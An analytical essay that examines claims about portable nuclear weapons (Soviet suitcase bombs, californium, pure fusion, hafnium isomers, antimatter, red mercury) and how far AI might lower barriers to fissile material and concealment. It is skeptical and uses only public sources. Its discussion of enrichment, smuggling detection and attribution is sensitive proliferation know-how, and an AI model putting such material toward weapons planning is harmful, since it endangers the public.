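The idea that someone has already built a nuclear bomb in a suitcase comes largely from Alexander Lebed, a retired general who was secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996. That July, after reports that Chechen separatists had obtained small nuclear weapons, he set up a commission under his deputy Vladimir Denisov to find out where all such weapons were. Lebed lost his job in October. In May 1997 he told a visiting US congressional delegation that he could confirm that 132 devices had been produced but could account for only 48. He made the story public that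 September on the television programme *60 Minutes*. He described a 60 by 40 by 20 cm case holding a bomb with a yield of about a kiloton, which one person could set off.

Lebed's numbers kept changing. An American diplomatic cable about the May meeting gives the total as 100, not 132. After the story broke, he said he had not had time to find out how many devices there were, and later put the total between 100 and 500.

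The official denials were not much more reliable. Russian officials first said that all their nuclear weapons were under strict control, and then that the country had never made such bombs. General Igor Valynkin, whose directorate guarded the weapons, said that even the United States could not afford them. Another general said a nuclear device had to weigh at least about 200 kg. Parrish points out that the United States had for years kept several hundred bombs that weighed less than a seventh of that.

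Alexei Yablokov, a former environmental adviser to President Yeltsin, then backed Lebed. He said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had ordered the bombs, so the Defence Ministry had no record of them. This would explain how they could go missing, but Yablokov may have confused them with nuclear mines, which were generally heavier and meant for blocking an enemy's advance. He said there had been 700 bombs, the same number as the Soviet army's entire stock of nuclear mines.

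*Suitcase Nukes* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2002), the most careful public investigation, concluded that the Soviet Union probably built portable nuclear weapons and probably did not lose any. Soviet forces had removed most nuclear weapons from the outlying republics before the country broke up. Ukraine was the most worrying exception, but Russian and Ukrainian officials had checked the serial number of every warhead there against the central records in Moscow. Lebed later said that the report about Chechnya that had prompted his inquiry was false.

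The study gives most weight to the fact that no terrorist group has ever used such a bomb or credibly threatened to. Chechen fighters, who had fought two wars against Russia, had a strong motive to do so. That they never did is good evidence that they had no working bomb, but weaker evidence that nobody ever stole one, because a stolen bomb might not have worked for long. Valynkin had said that small nuclear weapons needed new components every few months. A device stolen in the early 1990s would have missed as many as 20 services by 2002 and, according to the study, would probably have produced little or no nuclear yield.

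The study also acknowledges limits on what it can establish. Nearly all the public information came from a few months of political argument in which almost everyone had a motive to mislead. Security at Russian storage sites in the early 1990s was so poor that thefts might have gone unnoticed.

*Suitcase Nukes* (Sokov, 2004) reports that Denisov later said his commission had finished its work and had checked the records against the weapons, which its members "counted on fingers". But in 1997 he had said he could not be certain that no such weapons remained outside Russia, so his later account does not fully settle the matter. Articles in the Russian press in February 2004 said that the devices weighed 30 kg, had a yield of 0.5 to 2 kilotons, and had never left two secret storage sites for use by troops.

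Lewis (2007), on the blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes an FBI official responsible for weapons of mass destruction: "No one has been able to truly identify the existence of these devices." The comment is fair for suitcase bombs but too sceptical if it also covers backpack bombs, which the United States certainly had.

Even if Lebed's story were entirely true, it would not show that anyone can build a pocket-sized bomb. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the word "suitcase" misleading, because the devices weighed at least 60 pounds and probably needed two people to move them. Lebed's claim was also about theft from a superpower's arsenal, and preventing that depends on guarding the weapons, regardless of what AI can do.

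### Californium bullets

Another suggestion is to use a different element, californium, a metal that is almost entirely man-made on Earth. Some of its isotopes (forms with different numbers of neutrons) have smaller critical masses than plutonium. In July 1961 *Popular Science* wrote that a californium bomb "need be no bigger than a pistol bullet" and that a hand-held gun could fire bullets with the force of 10 tons of TNT.

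Encyclopedias give the critical mass of a bare sphere of californium-252, the isotope in commercial use, as about 2.7 kg. That sphere would be about 7 cm across, slightly larger than a tennis ball, so a californium bullet was never realistic.

The scarcity of californium is a much bigger problem. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is the only producer in the West. According to *Production of Cf-252 and other transplutonium isotopes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, the laboratory made 10.2 grams of californium-252 in 78 production campaigns between 1966 and May 2019. One bare critical mass is nearly 270 times that amount.

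Californium-252 could not be saved up either, because half of any stock decays in about 2.6 years. At Oak Ridge's average production of about 0.19 grams a year, the stock would level off at around 0.7 grams, when decay matched production. Maintaining 2.7 kg would take about 700 grams of new californium every year, thousands of times Oak Ridge's average. At the 1999 price of $60 per microgram, the first 2.7 kg would cost over $160 billion.

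Californium-252 decays so quickly that a 2.7 kg sphere would also give off about 100 kilowatts of heat, easily enough to melt it, and a lethal amount of neutron radiation. Californium-251 lasts much longer, with a half-life of about 900 years, but its critical mass is about twice as large. It is also hard to accumulate, because in a reactor it readily absorbs another neutron and becomes californium-252.

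Better methods can increase production somewhat. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *As californium-252 demand continues to climb, ORNL is increasing production* describes a new chemical process that shortens separation by about a week, and the laboratory plans to irradiate more material each year. An AI might well find further improvements. But an atom of ordinary uranium has to absorb more than a dozen neutrons to become californium-252, and many atoms split along the way. Making kilograms would take a huge reactor programme, and anyone able to run one could make plutonium far more easily.

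### What better engineering could change

No amount of intelligence can change how many neutrons a fission releases, how far they travel through metal, how much energy each fission gives or how fast californium decays. An AI could calculate these values more accurately than people have, but its results would be close to the current ones because physicists have measured them for decades.

These facts do not set an exact minimum weight for a finished weapon, because that depends on how far engineering can reduce the fissile material, how heavy the rest of the device is, and how much of the material splits before the bomb blows apart. Engineers have made great progress on all three. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, and less than twenty years later the W54 weighed about 50. Human designers did this with computers that were primitive by today's standards.

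As far as the public record shows, no country has since fielded a lighter one. Designers may have come close to a practical limit, but armies also lost interest, and the United States retired the Davy Crockett in 1972. The lack of progress therefore does not prove that 51 pounds (23 kg) is the minimum. An AI might be able to design a somewhat lighter bomb, but one that fit comfortably in a pocket would have to be at least twenty times lighter, and there is no published evidence that this is possible at a useful yield.

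A lighter bomb would also be harder to make. Russian sources in the 1990s described miniature weapons as more complex than ordinary warheads, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought terrorists were much less likely to assemble a portable bomb than a crude one. The American designers had decades of experience and a nuclear test site. A small group or an AI working in secret would have no such site, and its first bomb would probably be large.

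Making a nuclear weapon small enough for a pocket would add little to the danger. In 1945 Oppenheimer worried about a bomb in a crate, and a truck can carry far more than a backpack can. A pocket-sized bomb would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unless someone could make a nuclear explosion without either.

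## Nuclear explosions without fissile material

Even the lightest fission weapons had to be carried in a backpack or fired by a gun crew, so a pocket-sized bomb that could destroy a city would need an energy source that has no critical mass. Writers have suggested three real sources: fusion without a fission trigger, energy stored in certain atomic nuclei, and antimatter. Swindlers have also promoted red mercury, a substance that does not exist.

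| Source of energy | Energy per gram (joules) | TNT with the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 4,200 | 1 gram |
| Hafnium-178m2, an excited form of hafnium | 1.3 billion | About 300 kg |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 74 billion | About 18 tons |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | About 300 billion | Over 70 tons |
| Antimatter, meeting an equal mass of matter | 180 trillion | About 43,000 tons |

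All of these except TNT hold enough energy for a very small and very powerful bomb. The hard part is making the material, or releasing its energy all at once with something portable. A proposal can fail because known physics forbids it, for example if it needs a bomb to release more energy than its contents hold. It can also fail because nobody can do it with present knowledge and equipment, and AI could help only with this second kind of failure.

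### Pure fusion

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires extremely hot fuel. The easiest fuel to ignite is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It must reach at least about 45 million degrees to ignite, according to figures in *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT* (Jones and von Hippel, 1998). Fuel that hot flies apart, so it must also be dense enough for sufficient nuclei to collide first. For fusion to release as much energy as the heating used, the number of particles per cubic centimetre multiplied by the number of seconds they stay together must reach about 10¹⁴.

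A magnetic fusion reactor can use a very thin gas because it holds the gas for about a second. In laser fusion, only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, for about a ten-billionth of a second, so the fuel must be about ten billion times denser than the gas in the reactor. Fusion fuel must also receive a great deal of concentrated energy before it gives any back, whereas a fission chain reaction can start from one neutron and grow by itself. Even a speck of fusion fuel may therefore need an enormous trigger.

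In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories were openly studying ways to trigger fusion with high explosives or huge electrical pulses. Jones, Kidder and von Hippel (1998) worried that such research could lead to pure fusion weapons.

Jones and von Hippel estimated that a weapon based on the most developed unclassified method would weigh about three tonnes, some 130 times as much as the Davy Crockett's warhead, and yield the equivalent of 0.5 to 2.5 tons of TNT. Neutrons would carry away four fifths of the fusion energy, leaving little for blast, so as a bomb it would be no better than ordinary explosives of the same weight. It might be more dangerous as a radiation weapon. In a built-up area the neutrons could kill people 100 to 300 metres away, perhaps making it comparable to a chemical warhead of similar weight. The estimate is preliminary, and they allowed that engineers might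 reduce the weight and that burning the fuel more efficiently could raise the yield considerably. It is good evidence about one method in 1998, but it does not prove that every pure fusion weapon must be heavy.

A bomb without fissile material would probably still depend on the nuclear industry, because it would need tritium, which, like plutonium, comes from reactors. Ray Kidder, a retired weapons physicist, told Jones and von Hippel that deuterium alone was unlikely to ignite in pure fusion experiments. They suggested that governments might have to control tritium if pure fusion weapons became possible.

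The nuclear explosions that people have produced without fissile material are tiny. In 1992 Russian laboratories reported up to 10¹⁴ neutrons from fusion driven by high explosives, equivalent to about 60 milligrams of TNT. Private companies have not come close to a weapon either. In August 2026 one of them, Fuse, announced the highest neutron yield of any fusion company, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). By the same conversion, that is less than a milligram of TNT.

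Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, doubted that this work would produce a weapon, but in 1997 he still asked President Clinton not to fund research towards one. Richard Garwin, another veteran weapons physicist, also thought that damaging explosions did "not look promising" with high explosives, but wanted the test ban treaty to cover them anyway. Wanting to ban a weapon one thinks unlikely is reasonable, especially when the ban has few drawbacks.

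The physicist André Gsponer was much more worried. In *From the lab to the battlefield?*, he calls atomic and hydrogen bombs the first two generations of nuclear weapons and puts later concepts such as the neutron bomb in a third. The fourth generation would trigger the explosion with advanced technology such as a very powerful laser, magnetic compression, isomers or antimatter. He argues that the difficulty of turning laboratory fusion explosions into weapons "may be the only remaining significant barrier" to their spread, and that nanotechnology could help overcome it. His longer paper, *Fourth Generation Nuclear Weapons*, has a section on "nuclear bullets".

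The sceptics' best arguments predate Gsponer's papers but still bear on his claim. He was right to expect progress in the laboratory, but the "only remaining" barrier is to replace a stadium-sized machine with something that fits in a weapon, and nobody has shown how to do that.

### What the National Ignition Facility achieved

According to Peace Magazine's *Pure Fusion Weapons?*, researchers first have to get more energy out of the fuel than the trigger delivers, and then somebody has to make the whole device small enough to carry. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California achieved the first step in December 2022.

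The National Ignition Facility's lasers delivered about 2 megajoules, equivalent to about half a kilogram of TNT, and the target released 3.15 megajoules, equivalent to about 0.75 kg. The building is as big as three football fields, according to R&D World, and the target is the size of a BB pellet. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, about a hundred times the fusion yield. The battery of a large electric car holds about that much, so supplying the energy is less of a problem than concentrating it. The lasers had to deliver the 2 megajoules to a very small volume within billionths of a second.

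The record yield is now 8.6 megajoules, or about 2 kg of TNT, which R&D World dates to 7 April 2025. The lasers supplied 2.08 megajoules, so the target released about four times the energy it received. Notebookcheck points out that the shot still used more energy overall than it produced. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) describes a planned upgrade that would increase the laser energy by 20 per cent and might raise yields to 30 megajoules (about 7 kg of TNT) or more. Higher yields also strain the equipment, and *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy.

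The facilities are getting bigger. In August 2026 the company Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, agreed to work with it, according to NNSA (2026). Governments have long relied on this difference in size. In 1975 the United States argued that laser fusion experiments did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jones and von Hippel think the United States was assuming that nobody could shrink the lasers and their power supplies enough to fit on a missile or in a bomber.

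That assumption still looks sound, but it is a judgement about engineering. No known physical law requires a trigger to be as large as a building. It is uncertain how small one could be, and past estimates have been far too optimistic. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls had predicted about sixty years earlier that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took 2 million. Nuckolls had only a pencil and a simple one-dimensional simulation, and modern simulations are far better. But researchers discovered much of the difficulty by building larger lasers and finding that the fuel still did not ignite.

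AI already contributes to this research. Evangelista quotes a Livermore official on using AI to "optimize shots and extract deeper insights", and the Department of Energy aims to use it in its Genesis Mission to help design experiments and analyse large datasets. NIF also serves a weapons purpose, because its experiments recreate conditions in a nuclear detonation and supply data for computer models that help check that ageing warheads still work (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

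None of this work is aimed at making the trigger portable. Better targets could raise the yield from the same laser or perhaps allow ignition with a smaller one. Even if AI halved the laser energy needed, which would be a great scientific success, the equipment would still need a very large building. A pocket-sized weapon would need a different kind of trigger, and running today's experiments more efficiently may do little to help AI find one.

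### The hafnium bomb

A nucleus can store energy and release it without splitting or fusing. Most excited nuclei lose their extra energy almost at once, usually as gamma rays, but a few, called isomers, keep it for much longer. One isomer, hafnium-178m2, has a half-life of 31 years. Each nucleus stores 2.45 million electronvolts of extra energy, while a chemical reaction typically releases a few electronvolts per molecule. A weapon would need a way to make all the nuclei release this energy together.

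In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported a possible way to do this. They aimed a dental X-ray machine at less than a microgram of the isomer and counted a few per cent more gamma rays at two energies. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) explains why other physicists doubted the result. The excess was less than three standard deviations above the background, and the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicts. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, the arms-control scientist Peter Zimmerman wrote that the data looked "mostly like noise" to him, with almost as many gamma-ray lines weakened as strengthened.

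Some American defence officials were more enthusiastic. At a briefing, Zimmerman heard that the Pentagon had apparently estimated a yield of two kilotons for a five-pound hafnium hand grenade. That yield is physically impossible, because five pounds of the pure isomer holds only about 0.7 kilotons. The grenade would also have been highly radioactive, and no soldier could have thrown it far enough to survive. Others later reduced the estimate to two tons. Zimmerman also heard at the briefing that Russia was probably well ahead, a claim based partly on a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose American intelligence did not know.

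Zimmerman asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, to review the evidence. They found the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". They also doubted that a bomb would work even if X-rays could trigger the isomer. An explosion needs a chain reaction, in which the radiation from one nucleus triggers others, and nobody knew how to produce one. The isomer's ordinary decay would also fill the material with gamma rays, so any chain reaction would begin too early and fizzle, scattering radioactive hafnium.

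JASON recommended a better experiment, and researchers from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne laboratories carried it out. Their X-ray source at Argonne was 100,000 times more intense than the original machine, so a real effect should have been obvious. In 2001 they reported no triggered decay. Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the low-energy X-rays needed to trigger it. The researchers replaced the target with thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, repeated the experiment with much lower-energy X-rays, and again found no triggered decay. Hazi (2006) reports in *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* that their limit on the probability of triggering was more than 100,000 times below the level Collins had claimed.

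Collins rejected this result too, saying the new target contained too little of the isomer. His group moved to a powerful X-ray source in Japan and reported a stronger effect at one energy. The theorist Evgenii Tkalya then calculated that the proposed mechanism was many orders of magnitude too weak to explain the reported effect. James Carroll, a former member of Collins's group, ran several experiments with new collaborators and found no effect.

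The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, still budgeted $30 million for hafnium over the 2004 and 2005 fiscal years and set up a panel on how to produce it in bulk. Collins told the panel that a golf ball filled with the isomer would hold as much energy as 10 tons of explosive. William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist on the panel, asked its chairman to also invite someone from the Argonne experiments. By Herrmannsfeldt's account, the chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive".

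Herrmannsfeldt calculated that the scheme would lose energy even if Collins was right. Only about one in 600 of the relevant X-ray absorptions would trigger a nucleus, so it would take about 16 million electronvolts of X-rays to release 2.45 million. The isomer was also hard to produce and purify. Existing accelerators yielded micrograms, and even the samples for the Argonne experiments contained only about four parts of isomer in 10,000. The isomer differs in mass from ordinary hafnium-178 by less than a thousandth of the difference between uranium-235 and uranium-238, which are already hard to separate.

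DARPA cut the budget roughly in half in early 2004. After the Washington Post's magazine ran a cover story on the project, Congress barred the Defense Department from spending money on isomers. The Department of Energy then supported another test, whose results were still unpublished when Zimmerman wrote about it in 2007. A 2008 Livermore review concluded that no independent group had confirmed any of the positive findings.

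The history of fission helped keep the idea of isomer weapons alive. According to Zimmerman, the State Department acknowledged that they were impossible for now, but put them on the arms export control list because fission had gone from discovery to Hiroshima in less than seven years. The comparison overlooks that other laboratories quickly reproduced fission after its discovery, whereas the reported hafnium effect disappeared in better experiments.

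Triggering an isomer is physically possible. Researchers have done it with tantalum-180, but they used gamma rays of 2.8 million electronvolts to release only 75,000 electronvolts of stored energy. *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering* (2026) studies whether electrons could release the energy of several isomers, including hafnium-178m2, and presents the work as a possible step towards energy storage. A usable trigger would be a discovery, but a bomb would also need a chain reaction and a way to make large amounts of nearly pure isomer.

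### Antimatter

Antimatter consists of particles with the same mass as ordinary ones but the opposite charge. When a particle meets its antiparticle, they annihilate and their mass becomes energy, according to *E* = *mc*². If one gram of antimatter meets one gram of matter, the combined 0.002 kg becomes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. This is equivalent to about 43 kilotons of TNT, nearly three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Antimatter needs no trigger because it annihilates as soon as it touches ordinary matter.

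The obstacle to an antimatter weapon is producing the antimatter. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, estimates that it has made less than 10 nanograms ever. Annihilating 10 nanograms would release about 1.8 megajoules, as much as 0.43 kg of TNT. Fermilab in the United States once made about 2 nanograms a year, so the world total is larger, but still equivalent to no more than a few kilograms of TNT. Making one gram would take CERN about a billion years, even if it used its accelerators for nothing else.

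CERN also estimates that making antimatter takes about a billion times more energy than the antimatter contains. Making one gram would therefore take about 9 × 10²² joules, which is well over a century of world energy use at today's rate.

Smaller amounts of antimatter might trigger fusion, as Gsponer suggests. But even if all the energy from annihilation reached the fuel, matching the 2 megajoules from NIF's lasers would take about 11 nanograms, which is more than CERN has ever made.

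In an interview in CERN Courier, a physicist explains that producing antimatter on Earth will always take more energy than it gives back: "This is physics. It does not depend on our technological development." This rules out antimatter as a source of energy but not as a bomb, which only has to store energy produced by other means. Conservation of energy requires at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules to make a gram of antimatter along with the gram of matter that appears with it. At the wholesale electricity price Nielsen used for his kiloton of energy, that would cost only about $2 million. A gram of antimatter is out of reach because present methods would have to be about a billion times more efficient to approach this limit, and nobody knows how to close that gap or whether it can be closed.

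Storage is just as far behind. In March 2026 a team at CERN put 92 antiprotons, the antimatter version of protons, into a trap on a truck and drove them about eight kilometres around the site without losing any. Together they would release less energy than a mosquito has in flight. PRISMA++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026) reports that the team then kept them for more than a month. The team wants to measure antiprotons in quieter surroundings, and *What the truck* (Duncombe, 2026) describes possible deliveries to university laboratories.

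A gram would contain about 6 × 10²³ antiprotons. They carry the same charge and repel one another, so nobody could simply pack that many into a similar trap. Neutral antimatter would avoid this repulsion but would be harder to hold with electric and magnetic fields. Any failure of the container would set off the bomb, so it would be very dangerous to carry.

### Red mercury

Red mercury was supposed to offer nuclear destruction without the difficulty of making nuclear material. Stories about it spread in the late 1980s and flourished on the black market after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Sunday Times' *Red Mercury* (1992) described it as a compound of mercury and antimony oxides that had sold for up to £1 million a pint. The newspaper acknowledged that many Western scientists thought it was a hoax, but reported growing evidence that Iraq and Libya believed it was real. In a later version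 of the story, summarised by The New Republic, a bomb the size of a sandwich bag could destroy a city.

A chemical compound's own chemical energy is far too small to do this. In other versions, including one quoted by the Lowy Institute, buyers believed that red mercury worked together with conventional explosives. That claim is harder to dismiss on energy grounds alone, because an explosive might in principle trigger something else. But nobody has produced a sample that does this, and some sellers had ordinary mercury with colouring in it.

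According to the US Department of Energy's newsletter, the scam combined "a bogus material", an enigmatic name, exaggerated properties and some human greed. *In Which the Islamic State Falls for the Red Mercury Scam* (2015) reprints the passage, which the journalist C. J. Chivers quoted. The secrecy around real nuclear weapons also helped the scam, because a buyer could not check what Soviet designers had known, and a physicist's denial might look like part of a cover-up. The high price seemed to confirm the material's value.

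Belief in red mercury could have serious consequences. British prosecutors tried three men for seeking it and told the jury that it did not matter whether the substance existed, but the men were cleared, according to IBTimes UK. Islamic State was reportedly willing to pay up to $4 million for it, apparently because its members thought other jihadists had found some first. The American officials who promoted hafnium had a similar fear about Russia, but they had a published experiment that other physicists could test, while the red mercury trade had only rumours. ChemEd X's *The Doomsday Scam by C. J. Chivers* (2015) remarks that repeated debunking, including a 1998 journal article by Livermore scientists, had apparently only made red mercury seem more powerful and raised its price.

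## Obtaining fissile material and keeping it hidden

Nobody has found a working substitute for fissile material, so anyone who wants a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They face three barriers. The first is knowing how to design a bomb and make the material for it. The second is getting the material, which is scarce and guarded by governments. The third is industrial organisation, the ability to hire people, buy equipment, build plants and keep them running for years, if possible without anyone noticing. AI helps most obviously with knowledge, so its effect depends on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge. An American weapons laboratory tested this in the 1960s.

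### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials had worried since the late 1950s about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state got the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory at Livermore in California began testing whether such a country could design a nuclear weapon without classified information. It gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and who could use published literature and the laboratory's computers. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing so that facial expressions wouldn't reveal whether they were on the right track.

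The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took three years part-time, or about three years of one person's labour. The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. After their last briefing, Dobson and Selden heard that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The bomb was too big for a missile, but a truck could have carried it.

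So secrecy about design was already weak protection sixty years ago. The physicists did know that a bomb would work, which gave them a great advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, as saying publicly in 1945 that the big secret was that "the thing went off".

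The experiment is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. Scholars call what blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working alongside others who already have it. Nobody built the bomb either, so, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, the physicists never had to assemble a device without killing themselves.

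A capable AI could close some of these gaps, perhaps by catching the mistakes a mediocre team would make. But it could have saved the Nth country at most about three years of one physicist's work on the paper design.

### What the material costs

The same project also estimated the cost of producing plutonium, although nobody in it had to produce any. In an appendix on costs, C. R. Henry called plutonium production "the major expense". For a programme able to make five to ten weapons a year, a typical estimate for the reactor and processing plants was $60 million, more than half a billion in today's money. Running them would cost about $10 million a year, including the wages of several hundred people.

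Most of the Manhattan Project's money also went to producing fissile material. According to figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge accounted for about 63 per cent of the roughly $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945, and the plutonium works at Hanford for another 21 per cent. Los Alamos, which designed and assembled the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent and employed a couple of thousand people at most, far fewer than the plants did.

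A later programme would not have to spend this much. The United States built several kinds of uranium plant at once because it could not be sure which would work, and two of them account for about half the total cost. Some of the money also went on learning how to run such plants, which nobody had done before. Anyone starting now can choose one method and learn from eighty years of experience.

Enrichment has also become much easier. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, usually with gas centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to build the basic type, which dates from the 1960s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". He argues that access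 to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

If Kemp is right, obtaining fissile material had become much easier for governments before AI played any part. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts roughly ten others that know the whole process of making the material but have not built a bomb. Better technical advice would change little for those ten, because their main obstacles are political: alliances, treaties, and the likely reaction of their neighbours.

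Kemp's evidence is about countries, though, which have territory, budgets and police to keep strangers away from the site, and can claim to want nuclear power. A small group has none of these advantages. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and scientists, never came near producing fissile material. Selden, looking back decades later, thought a terrorist bomb was possible, but only for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

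### What specialists think AI adds

For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year asking specialists how AI might affect each stage of making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published the report, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the research. Their heading for the nuclear section is "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI can help run simulations, sort through technical literature and find faults in an existing plant, but it can't produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium or replace hands-on experience. States new to the field would gain most, because the established nuclear powers have already refined their designs and a group that needs a chatbot to answer basic questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

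This is informed opinion, not measurement. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. Some of the reasoning has also become less reassuring, because Bajema and Zarka rely a good deal on chatbots inventing facts and on the shortage of public data about weapons, and both matter less as models get better at reasoning. They concede that models with a mastery of physics, or robots able to do laboratory work, could change their assessment, but their point about fissile material does not depend on how capable the models are.

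The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, heard more concern when it interviewed 32 senior people for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Several were seriously concerned that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret enrichment easier. AI might make specialist skills more widely available, steer researchers away from dead ends, or even find new methods of enrichment. The interviewees also stressed how difficult it is to set up and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

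The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both treat fissile material as the main obstacle and they cover different questions. The Vienna study examined what AI is likely to do within a decade, whereas the interviews collected things that could go wrong. Shaw and colleagues present a range of views without claiming a consensus, and they deliberately left out whether AI helps people with little skill. Kemp was one of the 32, so the worry about enrichment is not entirely independent of his earlier argument. Neither study includes an example of AI having made fissile material easier to get.

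### Guarding the knowledge

AI companies can act only on the knowledge barrier. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic was already running it on real conversations and planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

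FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the agency drew up a list of warning signs and the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, which spared them from using customers' conversations. An error rate of 4 per cent on 300 prompts is about a dozen mistakes, so the figure is rough. It is also a poor guide to how useful an alarm would be in practice, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is a student, an engineer or just curious. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of a million harmless conversations, someone would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms, probably far more than the genuine ones.

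More recent restrictions go beyond flagging. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for one model released in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains "such as biology and cybersecurity". Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. The choice of biology and cybersecurity as examples fits Choussat's view that AI advice matters most for weapons that depend more on expertise than on industry.

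None of this restricts someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Allison and Herzog therefore want export controls to cover downloadable models that users could retrain for weapons work. Such controls would be hard to enforce, and the Nth Country Experiment suggests that they would provide only modest protection even if they worked. Still, a filter costs very little compared with an inspection system, and it might delay someone who already has fissile material.

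### Hiding a factory and hiding a bomb

People who call a nuclear weapon "hard to detect" may mean that it is hard to find the plant that makes the material, the finished weapon in storage, or the weapon on the move, or that it is hard to identify who used it. These tasks differ quite a bit in difficulty.

Production is usually the easiest stage to notice. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium give off detectable emissions or need large buildings, and their operators have to buy unusual equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks the sites that countries declare, and governments also use satellites and intercepted communications. Inspectors largely missed a big Iraqi programme until 1991. Since then, outsiders have exposed undeclared Iranian facilities, a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and a revived programme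 in North Korea, though these cases don't show how many programmes went undiscovered.

Centrifuges make the problem worse, because a secret centrifuge programme is, in Kemp's words, "enormously difficult" to detect. Part of the reason, according to one of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees, is that a few bombs need vastly less enrichment than a nuclear power industry does, so a weapons plant can be much smaller than a commercial one. The weapon can then be assembled in a small laboratory. Governments have therefore concentrated on the material, because obtaining it is the last stage they have a good chance of detecting.

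A weapon in storage produces very little evidence that outsiders can detect. A state can check its own stock against its records, as Denisov's commission did in Russia, but no records show where a thief keeps a stolen weapon, so finding one depends mostly on informants and police work.

Radiation detectors at ports and borders give the authorities another chance to catch smuggled material in transit, and cheaper, networked sensors should improve their odds. The IAEA's incident database gives a rough idea of the traffic. Since 1993, governments have reported more than 4,000 cases of radioactive material going missing or turning up where it should not. Only a few hundred involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Of those, about a dozen involved highly enriched uranium and even fewer involved plutonium. These small numbers are encouraging, but the database includes only cases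 that were detected and that governments chose to report.

After an explosion, scientists could analyse the debris to find out where the material came from. Some of the interviewees feared that easier enrichment would undermine this attribution, presumably because investigators would have many more possible sources to consider. Attribution matters a great deal for deterring states, though less for deterring a cult that expects to die in the attack. Gubrud's remark about how hard it is to kill with impunity depends on the victim knowing whom to hit back.

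Concealment is therefore a strong premise for a finished bomb of any size and a much weaker one for the industry behind it.

### A race between hiding and finding

The political scientists Allison and Herzog ask whether AI will give more help to those who hide nuclear programmes or to those who look for them. They distinguish proliferation-enabling technologies, such as AI advice and 3D printing, from detection-enhancing ones, such as better satellites and software that searches trade data. They think detection is ahead today, but they expect AI to favour concealment if it improves quickly.

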